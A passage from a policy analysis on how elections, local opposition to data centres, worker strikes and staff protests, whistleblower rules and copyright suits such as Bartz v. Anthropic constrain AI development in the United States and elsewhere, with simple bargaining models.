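The results alone can't show whether attacking data centres helped candidates win. Democrats did so well almost everywhere that the candidates who did this might have won anyway. Comparing them with similar Democrats who ran on other issues would be a better test, but a difficult one, because candidates tend to raise an issue where they already expect it to help.

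The evidence that politicians responded to public opinion is stronger. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Whether or not they judged voters correctly, many of these candidates will take office having promised to act.

### What the new Congress could do

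Hashim expects a federal law on advanced AI in early 2027, stronger than the FRONTIER Act and with a narrower override of state laws. He thinks it could require the most powerful models to pass tests and gain approval before release. One of his reasons is that legislators will be less afraid of the industry's money after its poor results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

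The law will be harder to pass than the size of the Democrats' victory suggests. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if the Democrats end up with 56 seats, as Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, they will need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the upper end of Hashim's range for the House, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The law therefore probably depends on Trump's signature. Hashim thinks he might sign, because he hates losing and the companies are likely to soften their opposition.

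Newton is more cautious about what Congress will achieve. After 2016 many politicians wanted to regulate social media, but Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating.

Investors don't seem to expect a sharp slowdown from Washington. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts expect AI spending to remain strong in 2027. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45 per cent of the capacity that companies planned to add in the United States.

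## Local opposition to data centres

Most bans on data centres come from towns and counties rather than Congress. Training and running AI takes many specialised chips, which are housed in data centres that need electricity, cooling and permits. A county board, a utility regulator or a court can therefore delay the computing power that an AI company is counting on. Race models usually leave out such delays or treat computing power as something money buys. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, for example, developers buy it at a price that the "principal" sets, whereas a real developer with plenty of money may still have to wait for a zoning vote.

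### Where residents can intervene

A large project in the United States usually needs most of the approvals below, though the order and details vary by state.

| Step | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a site | The developer and landowners, sometimes with officials who have signed confidentiality agreements | Very little until the plan becomes public |
| Permission to use the land | A town or county board | Speak at hearings, vote members out, sue or, in some places, force a referendum |
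| Tax breaks | Local councils and state legislatures | Lobby and vote |
| Permits for water use and for emissions from generators | Usually state or local agencies | Comment, ask for a hearing, appeal |
| Electricity supply | The utility, the grid operator and often a state regulator | Comment or join the case as a formal party |
| Construction | Local inspectors and the courts | Sue over permits, noise or damage |

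Residents' power is greatest over land use, because a local board can refuse a project. Relae, a climate company that tracks these disputes, counted 16 projects that local opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026. Local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

A developer can sometimes avoid one approval by seeking a different one. For example, generating electricity on site reduces dependence on the grid, but according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), such plans can create more opposition, especially if they involve natural gas.

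### Saline Township, Michigan

In 2025 the developer Related Digital proposed a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle on farmland in Saline Township, a community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor. It would need about 1.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

Neighbours organised against the plan because they objected to the loss of farmland and worried about their wells, noise and electricity bills. In September the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Michigan law forbids a community to ban a land use completely if there is a demonstrated need for it.

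The township settled in October and let the project go ahead. In return, the developer promised about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, and accepted limits on noise and later expansion. A neighbour asked to join the case to challenge the settlement, but the judge refused.

Opponents then turned to the state's electricity regulator. They and Michigan's attorney general wanted a full hearing, in which outside parties could question the utility's witnesses. In December the regulator approved the power contracts without such a hearing, though it set conditions meant to protect other customers from the cost. Construction went ahead. Fortune (2026), which values the project at $16 billion, presents it as a case of "community opposition steamrolled by corporate momentum".

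The opposition did change the terms, though the $14 million the township got is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the project's value. A bargaining model helps to explain why it couldn't change them more. The township's alternative to a deal was a lawsuit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it put the harm from the data centre at $30 million, thought it had an 80 per cent chance of losing in court and expected to spend $5 million on the case. Fighting would then cost it 0.8 × 30 + 5, or $29 million on average, so it would settle for as little as $1 million. With only a 20 per cent chance of losing, fighting would cost $11 million on average and the township would hold out for at least $19 million. The example shows how much a state's zoning law can affect a small community's bargaining power by changing its chances in court.

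### How many projects opposition has stopped

Three organisations publish the main counts of data centre projects affected by local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Its report *Q1 2026* called that quarter the most disruptive on record. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, using figures from Heatmap Pro, a research service that surveys officials, regulatory filings and local media. Relae counts projects that stopped because of community opposition, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*.

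| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |
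| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

For the third quarter, Heatmap Pro's figure is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its total is still too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose how much they plan to invest. But a project cancelled after local opposition may also have lacked a customer or a power supply. Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro both sell research on these disputes, so they have some interest in the problem looking large.

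Cancellations of data centre projects have risen. Relae counted seven in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Heatmap Pro counted six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and by its figures the projects cancelled in the third quarter of 2026 were worth more than all those cancelled in 2025. Organised opposition has also spread, though perhaps less steadily than headlines suggest. Fortune reported that the number of active groups on Data Center Watch's list rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, but it had reached only 843 by the second quarter's report.

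The share of planned capacity affected is harder to estimate. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is about 4 per cent of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035. Industrial Info Resources, a market research company, lists $205 billion of projects as cancelled or on hold for any reason, equal to roughly 7 per cent of the approximately $3 trillion of projects due to start between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap Pro's $260 billion would equal about 9 per cent of that total.

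Recent proposals have fared much worse. TechSpot reports that the projects opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 amounted to more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026 were cancelled. Opposition seems to be a large problem for developers announcing new sites, though a small one for the industry's pipeline as a whole.

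### Moratoria

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on data centres. A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually meant to give officials time to write rules. Governor Hochul's order covers new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), and can last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It halts $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

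Maine had nearly become the first state to pause large data centres. Its legislators approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after they refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay. The state did end its tax incentives for data centres, which was a partial gain for opponents.

The Texas measure could matter more, since Texas has the most planned construction of any state by value. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving data centre connections to the state's grid until the state had audited the projects (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audits cover up to 300 projects, most of them data centres, but the grid operator had already planned some of the audits (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Cobler's *Data center audit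 lacks specifics* reports that industry leaders praised the order, while policy watchers doubted that it would curb growth much. The industry's praise suggests that developers did not expect the order to stop them building.

Some local governments now act before anyone has proposed a data centre in their area. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota.

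### The November ballot measures

Americans voted on 41 data centre measures in November 2026, all of them local. The measures were spread over ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, and 77 per cent of voters took the restrictive side.

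Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, includes outright bans, limits on electricity use, votes on particular sites, rules that require voters' approval for future projects, and advisory questions, which officials can ignore. The forty victories therefore do not mean that forty projects were blocked. Most of the places that voted already had organised opposition, so the results don't show how a typical town would vote.

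The voters' reasons were also mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. A developer can compromise on some of these objections, for example by paying for its own power lines or using less water, but it has much less to offer someone who thinks the AI itself is dangerous.

### Slower, or somewhere else?

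A constraint is *binding* if relaxing it would change the result, so local opposition is binding if AI companies would have more computing power without it. They might not, because grid connections, electrical equipment and chips can also run short. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late, but projects can be late for reasons other than local opposition.

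Some people in finance and property take the threat seriously. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning about temporary bans, although such bans may only delay projects. The property company CBRE found that local approvals had joined power and fibre-optic connections as a concern in the first half of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, also reports that only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main American markets was vacant. With so little vacant space, companies would probably have used many of the buildings that opponents stopped.

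But CBRE also found record construction. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, and *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment kept rising despite the second-quarter disruption. Local opposition has therefore not stopped the boom, though construction might have grown even faster without it.

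Part of the explanation is that a blocked project can reappear. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a proposed data centre. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer kept the site and switched to a cooling design that used much less water. Two months later Microsoft dropped a project in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. Neighbouring Mount Pleasant soon approved a large expansion of the company's existing campus.

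Nobody seems to have counted how often local opposition drives data-centre developers elsewhere. The best national evidence is indirect. Vincent reports that Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia, long the world's largest data-centre market, in capacity under construction. Developers may have left Virginia because residents opposed them, but cheaper land or quicker access to electricity could also explain the move.

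Relocation also makes counts of cancelled projects a poor measure of lost computing power. A company that needs four data centres and knows that half of its proposals will fail can propose eight. A tracker would then record four cancellations worth billions of dollars, but the company would still have the four data centres it needed. It would have spent more on land, lawyers and payments to communities, and it might have finished some months later.

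This strategy works only while enough places accept data centres. Superior's moratorium shows how a proposal in one town can close a neighbouring town to developers. Developers can build abroad, but Data Center Watch has also recorded opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa, and the American government restricts exports of the most advanced chips. At home, developers are going to court to reopen sites, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that they have begun to win.

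How much a delay matters depends on when the decisive research happens. A large data centre often takes two years or more to plan and build, so most projects that opponents blocked in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. If the decisive research happens in 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, companies will do it mainly in buildings that already exist or are under construction. If progress takes another decade, a permanent shortage of sites could slow it considerably.

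Local opposition can slow an AI race without making it more careful. In the first two-company example, suppose opposition makes computing power more expensive and lowers Company A's payoff by 2 whatever it does. Against a careful rival, A now gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 2 and −1. A still goes fast, because the loss is the same either way. Now suppose that going fast requires many more data centres, so that opposition lowers A's payoff by 5 if it goes fast and only 1 if it is careful. Against a careful rival, A then gets 2 by going fast and 4 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets −1 and 0, so A chooses to be careful either way. Residents who only wanted to protect their wells would have made the company more careful, but only because going fast happened to require more land, water and electricity.

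## Workers: strikes, contracts and refusals inside AI companies

AI companies need workers as well as land and electricity, and workers can refuse to work. Writers, dockworkers and clerks can withhold labour from employers that adopt AI. Researchers and engineers at AI companies can refuse tasks, speak out or quit. People who label data, make chips or build data centres can interrupt supplies that AI developers need. How much each group can win depends largely on how hard its members are to replace and when they stop work.

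### How much a company would pay to avoid a strike

Suppose an AI company loses v for every day that a research team is on strike. Replacing the team would take d days and cost h in hiring. The most the company should pay to avoid the strike is then

v × d + h.

If v is $2 million, d is 90 and h is $20 million, the limit is $200 million. If newcomers could learn the work in five days and hiring them cost $1 million, the limit would be $11 million. Economists call this leverage *hold-up*. The company has already paid for chips and buildings that are worth much less without the team, so the team can demand a share of their value.

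The value of v depends on when the strike happens. Just before a launch, a strike might cost the company $10 million a day, which raises the limit to $920 million. But if strikers can afford only 30 days without pay, the company can wait them out in an ordinary month at a cost of $60 million, and has no reason to offer more than that.

The same limit applies when workers want a company to behave differently rather than pay them more. A company might give up a $50 million contract to avoid losing $200 million, but not a $1 billion contract.

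### Writers, performers and dockworkers

In May 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, began a 148-day strike over several issues, including AI. According to Michigan Public (2023), 99 per cent of voting members approved the resulting contract. Studios can't treat an AI system as a writer or require writers to use one under the contract, though it doesn't ban AI. They must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI. The contract left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI.

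The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, goes a little further. According to a WGA summary, it keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but the summary mentions no right to refuse or to be paid. Ninety per cent of voting members approved the contract. The union's main concern in the talks was its health fund.

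Both contracts bind studios, not AI developers. Amazon and Apple run studios and also develop AI, but the contracts cover how their studios treat writers and scripts, not how they build AI. A developer that trains on scripts without a licence does not breach either contract, so writers who object have to go to court.

American video-game performers struck over AI from July 2024 to June 2025. They won a requirement that companies get their consent before using digital replicas of them. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, which stops a company from using strikers' replicas to make new material. In the formula, this clause stops AI from reducing d.

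Dockworkers won concessions much faster than the writers did. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days, when employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. The two sides settled the question of automation in January 2025, a week before a second strike was due. The contract bars fully automated equipment until 2030 but allows semi-automated cranes if employers protect jobs. The dockworkers were faster partly because studios had finished programmes to release during the writers' strike, whereas ports can't unload ships in advance. The dockworkers also had an unusual ally in Donald Trump, then president-elect, who publicly backed them on automation.

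West Coast dockworkers had made a different bargain in 1960, when their union accepted machinery and containers in return for higher pay and pensions and a guaranteed number of union jobs at each port (Le Trehondat, 2026, *États-Unis : IA sous contrôle syndical*). Neither dock agreement restricts the equipment makers, which can still sell to other ports.

More recent disputes concern monitoring and gradual job losses as well as replacement. Le Trehondat reports that in national talks in 2026, American refinery workers tried to stop managers using AI to track their movements and discipline them automatically. Deminne (2026) reports in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* that a union at Yale University says AI is reducing its membership of nearly 4,000 without mass layoffs. If the union is right, these losses will be hard to fight, because there is no single decision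 for a strike to reverse. Hyundai's union in South Korea declared in January 2026 that it would allow no humanoid robots into factories without an agreement. That case is unusual because Hyundai also owns the robots' developer, Boston Dynamics, so a deal could bind both developer and employer.

Not all unions want to resist AI. In *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, Arria (2026) describes members pushing back against leaders who have embraced it.

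### Staff revolts at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google had no competitive reason to do either, so this is relatively good evidence that employees changed a developer's conduct. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025.

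OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

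The old board had a formal duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to its investors, and it was the only body that could overrule the chief executive. Employees had used their leverage against it. Their motives were mixed, since many admired Altman and the crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. A modeller who added employees as players but assumed they would always favour caution would have got this case wrong.

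The next large protest was over military work. In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to refuse too (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 people signed it and that some employees of rival companies later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

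The letter addressed a prisoner's dilemma. A company that refuses alone loses the work to a rival, but if all of them refuse, none is at a disadvantage. The attempt at joint refusal failed. OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main supplier, and in April Google signed a contract allowing "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 Google employees had petitioned against the contract, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

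The table compares the three campaigns, using approximate staff numbers for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| Campaign | Signatures | Share of staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, Altman's dismissal, 2023 | More than 700 | Over 90% | The board reinstated him |
| Google, Pentagon contract, 2026 | 600 to 1,000 | About 0.5% or less | The contract went ahead |

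Three cases can't prove that the number of workers involved determined the outcome. Organising at Google had also become harder after Maven because the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Fortune (2026). Google also had more to lose by refusing Pentagon work in 2026. Its share of the original Maven contract was reportedly about $9 million, a trivial sum for the company, although managers hoped the work would grow. By April 2026, Google had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

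Some employees resigned instead. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one DeepMind safety researcher left after months of urging stronger limits on military use. A resignation draws attention, but if the people who care most leave first, those who remain are less likely to refuse the next contract.

Employees have also asked governments to act. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, ask the US government to support tools to pace AI. Fudenberg and Koh's paper opens with this request. The signatories say each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They accept the race modellers' account of the problem and want the US government to change the conditions the companies face. The statement does not threaten a strike or resignations.

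### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Employees of Google DeepMind in London want a contract that lets them refuse work on ethical grounds. In a vote of DeepMind staff who belong to the Communication Workers Union, 98 per cent backed seeking recognition, though the result does not measure support among all staff (Computer Weekly, *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*). In May 2026 Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions asked the government body that settles recognition disputes to allow a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The ballot would cover about 1,000 people, or 1,200 by another count.

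The organisers could win the ballot and still not get what they want. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company thinks staff can negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. British law supports much of this position. When the state imposes union recognition on an employer, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to include other subjects.

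A strike might bring those other subjects into negotiations. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reports that organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which employees would temporarily stop work on products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. British law protects strikes over pay, conditions and duties but not purely political ones, so organisers would probably have to present a strike as a dispute about what their employer can tell them to do.

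DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and the people Steinhorn interviewed said the company worries so much about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. These interviewees were union supporters and had an interest in sounding strong. Few workers in the industry belong to unions, also. Steinhorn cites a figure of 3.7 per cent for American computer and mathematical workers. Changes in the law may help in Britain, where Google opened its offices to recruiters from another union, Prospect, after unions gained a right to enter workplaces (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

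### Why Reis calls AI workers geopolitical actors

Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that employees matter partly because governments are unlikely to restrain their employers. States often gain power from large companies, so they prefer to rely on them. For example, the United States chose to exploit the private companies that ran the internet rather than join other countries in regulating it. Reis expects AI to follow the same pattern because both Washington and Beijing favour innovation over regulation.

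Reis argues that the people who design AI systems influence world politics through their work. Researchers and engineers choose how systems behave, companies compete to hire them, and Project Maven showed that they can act together. Reis therefore sees them as political actors in their own right and thinks efforts to govern AI should include them. Reis proposes working with them on tools and practices that would help them think about the political effects of their work and, if they choose, resist together.

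The argument gives modellers a good reason to stop treating a laboratory as a unitary actor. But a state that depends on an AI company has as much reason to suppress an employee revolt as to leave management alone. Such suppression might resemble Aschenbrenner's proposed government project, which would vet researchers and limit their freedom to leave. Reis concedes that resistance seems to have weakened in recent years, and the proposed remedy doesn't address the risk of being fired. The argument covers only researchers and engineers, not data labellers.

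### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who can't change a decision may still be able to tell outsiders about it. Contracts and the threat of lawsuits make this risky. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the policy after the press reported it.

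Google DeepMind had a similar lifetime ban on criticism. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over military contracts, criticised the company publicly anyway. Within weeks a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it publicly, Breese reports. In both cases publicity changed a company's policy quickly, perhaps because dropping the policy did the company much less harm than defending it would have.

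Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies pointed out in an open letter that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Engineers on other teams and most contractors would have to rely on more general laws.

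The European Union's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers throughout the United States. None of these measures gives an employee the power to stop a release. A leak matters only if courts, customers or officials penalize the dangerous conduct.

### Data labellers and chip makers

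People who label data have little leverage, although developers need their work. In 2021 and 2022, a contractor in Kenya paid workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had labelled data or moderated content for large technology companies voted in Nairobi to form a union. In 2025, another contractor, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI, amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such disputes delayed an AI developer. Developers can usually move the work to another contractor or country, so d is small.

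Making advanced memory chips is different because few companies can do it. In April 2026 about 40,000 workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea rallied for a larger share of the profits from the AI boom (Turki, 2026, *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits*). Many then skipped the night shift. The union said that shift's output fell by 58 per cent for chips Samsung makes to other companies' designs and by 18 per cent for memory chips (Reuters, 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay*). Samsung declined to comment. The figures cover one of three daily shifts, so Samsung lost roughly 6 per cent of a day's memory chip output.

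Nearly 48,000 Samsung workers planned a further 18-day strike, according to RTÉ (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a JPMorgan analyst estimated it would cost Samsung more than 4 trillion won in revenue. That is over 80 million won, or about $55,000, per striker. The timing favoured the union because Samsung had already sold all its 2026 production of HBM4, a type of memory used in AI processors. Some workers had left for a competitor, SK Hynix, which paid higher bonuses.

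Samsung Electronics and its union reached a deal eight hours before a strike was due to start, after South Korea's labour minister took the rare step of joining the talks, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union had demanded 15 per cent of the chip division's operating profit. It accepted special bonuses worth 10.5 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of voting members approved the deal, Quartz (2026) reports.

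The workers could have interrupted the supply of AI chips, but they used that power to get more money. The result resembles the introductory example in which a company pays its union and goes fast anyway. The new bonuses also give workers a direct interest in selling more chips, similar to American construction unions' interest in building data centres.

About 14,000 security officers in California who guard the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International (*14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). They work for staffing agencies, and the dispute was over alleged unfair labour practices, not AI development.

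### If AI can do the strikers' work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI could leave most workers without leverage. They compare AI with oil, since a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and taxes and so has less reason to educate them or listen to them. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then work up the hierarchy. Once AI produces most of the wealth, companies and governments would have little reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine propose spreading AI widely so that it makes individuals more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their leverage.

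Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, even if no AI system ever rebels. People's losses of economic and political influence can then reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that speed up automation.

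One reply is that people without jobs can still have power. Retired people can't strike, but governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government can more easily ignore its citizens' votes when it no longer needs their taxes or military service. Economists also argue that people will keep some jobs even if AI is better at everything, because computing power will be scarce and will be used where it is most valuable. That may be true, but workers would have little leverage if their company could quickly replace them.

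The evidence on oil is mixed too. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorships. In reply, *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) argues that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of revenue that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If this is right, AI's effect on democracy may depend heavily on whether governments collect the profits from AI themselves or still have to tax people.

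Workers' leverage could also rise before it falls. In the earlier example, a strike by the research team would cost the company up to $200 million. If AI makes each member more productive, the daily loss from a strike might rise from $2 million to $6 million. Even if replacing the team then takes 60 days instead of 90, the maximum cost rises to $380 million. It collapses only when AI can replace the team almost immediately. If replacement takes one day and there is no hiring cost, the maximum is $6 million.

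The people best placed to slow AI development may lose their leverage early, since *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that this is why they want a union now. A contract can protect workers after they lose the leverage that won it, but only until it expires. The writers' and dockworkers' agreements both expire in 2030, and what those unions can keep will depend on how well AI can do their members' work by then.

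## Copyright and data-protection lawsuits

Writers can sue AI companies that train models on their scripts, even though the Hollywood contracts don't bind those companies. Copyright owners have brought dozens of such cases in the United States alone. In Europe, regulators and privacy groups have challenged developers over the personal data in their training sets.

### How a lawsuit constrains a developer

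A court can issue an *injunction*, an order to stop doing something or to undo it, for example by deleting files. It can also award *damages*, unless the two sides reach a *settlement* first. American courts make each side hand over relevant documents, which may embarrass a developer or help the next person who sues. A ruling can also set a *precedent* that changes what every developer may train its next model on.

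An injunction removes an option, so it is a constraint in the modeller's sense. Damages and settlements are prices, and a developer can estimate them in advance:

expected cost = p × D + L + T,

where p is the probability of losing, D the damages, L the legal costs and T the cost of delay. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of losing $2 billion, and the case would cost it $50 million in lawyers and $100 million in delay. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 2,000 + 50 + 100, or $550 million. If the plaintiff would also spend $50 million on lawyers, it expects to gain $350 million from a trial. Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement between $350 million and $550 million. The range exists for the same reason as in Fearon's model of war, because fighting is expensive for both sides.

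D can be very large in American copyright cases. The owner of a work registered in time can claim *statutory damages* without proving loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. In a *class action*, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the damages are multiplied by the number of works in the class. The table applies these rates to the roughly 482,000 books in a class action against the AI company Anthropic, and to the 10.8 million works that news publishers list in their case against OpenAI.

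| Damages per work | 482,000 books | 10.8 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $362 million | $8.1 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | $324 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The figures in the last column are probably far too high. American law counts a compilation as one work, so a court might make one award for a whole newspaper issue. The judge has also already narrowed the publishers' claims.

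### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its chatbot, Claude, on their books. Anthropic's main defence was *fair use*, a rule that allows some copying without permission. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use counts in the defendant's favour if it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work.

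In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them. But he also ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by downloading more than 7 million pirated books and keeping them in a "central library".

In July Alsup let the authors sue over the piracy on behalf of a class, and within about six weeks Anthropic agreed to settle. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the trial, due that December, could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The table shows a lower figure because many of the 7 million files were duplicates or books that didn't qualify for the class.

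Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per book, which is four times the statutory minimum but only 2 per cent of the maximum. The per-book formula helps to explain why the company accepted. Alsup had already ruled against it on the pirated library, so the main uncertainty was the sum per book. If a jury had chosen $30,000, the bill would have exceeded the $13 billion the company had just raised from investors.

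A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. By then, owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected complaints that the settlement was too small and awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they had asked for. Some authors and publishers had opted out, and their separate lawsuits continue.

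Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic does not have to destroy any model. The settlement does not give it a licence for future training, though under Alsup's ruling it needs none for books it has bought. If a second-hand book costs $10 to buy and scan, Anthropic could have lawfully acquired all the books in the class for about $5 million.

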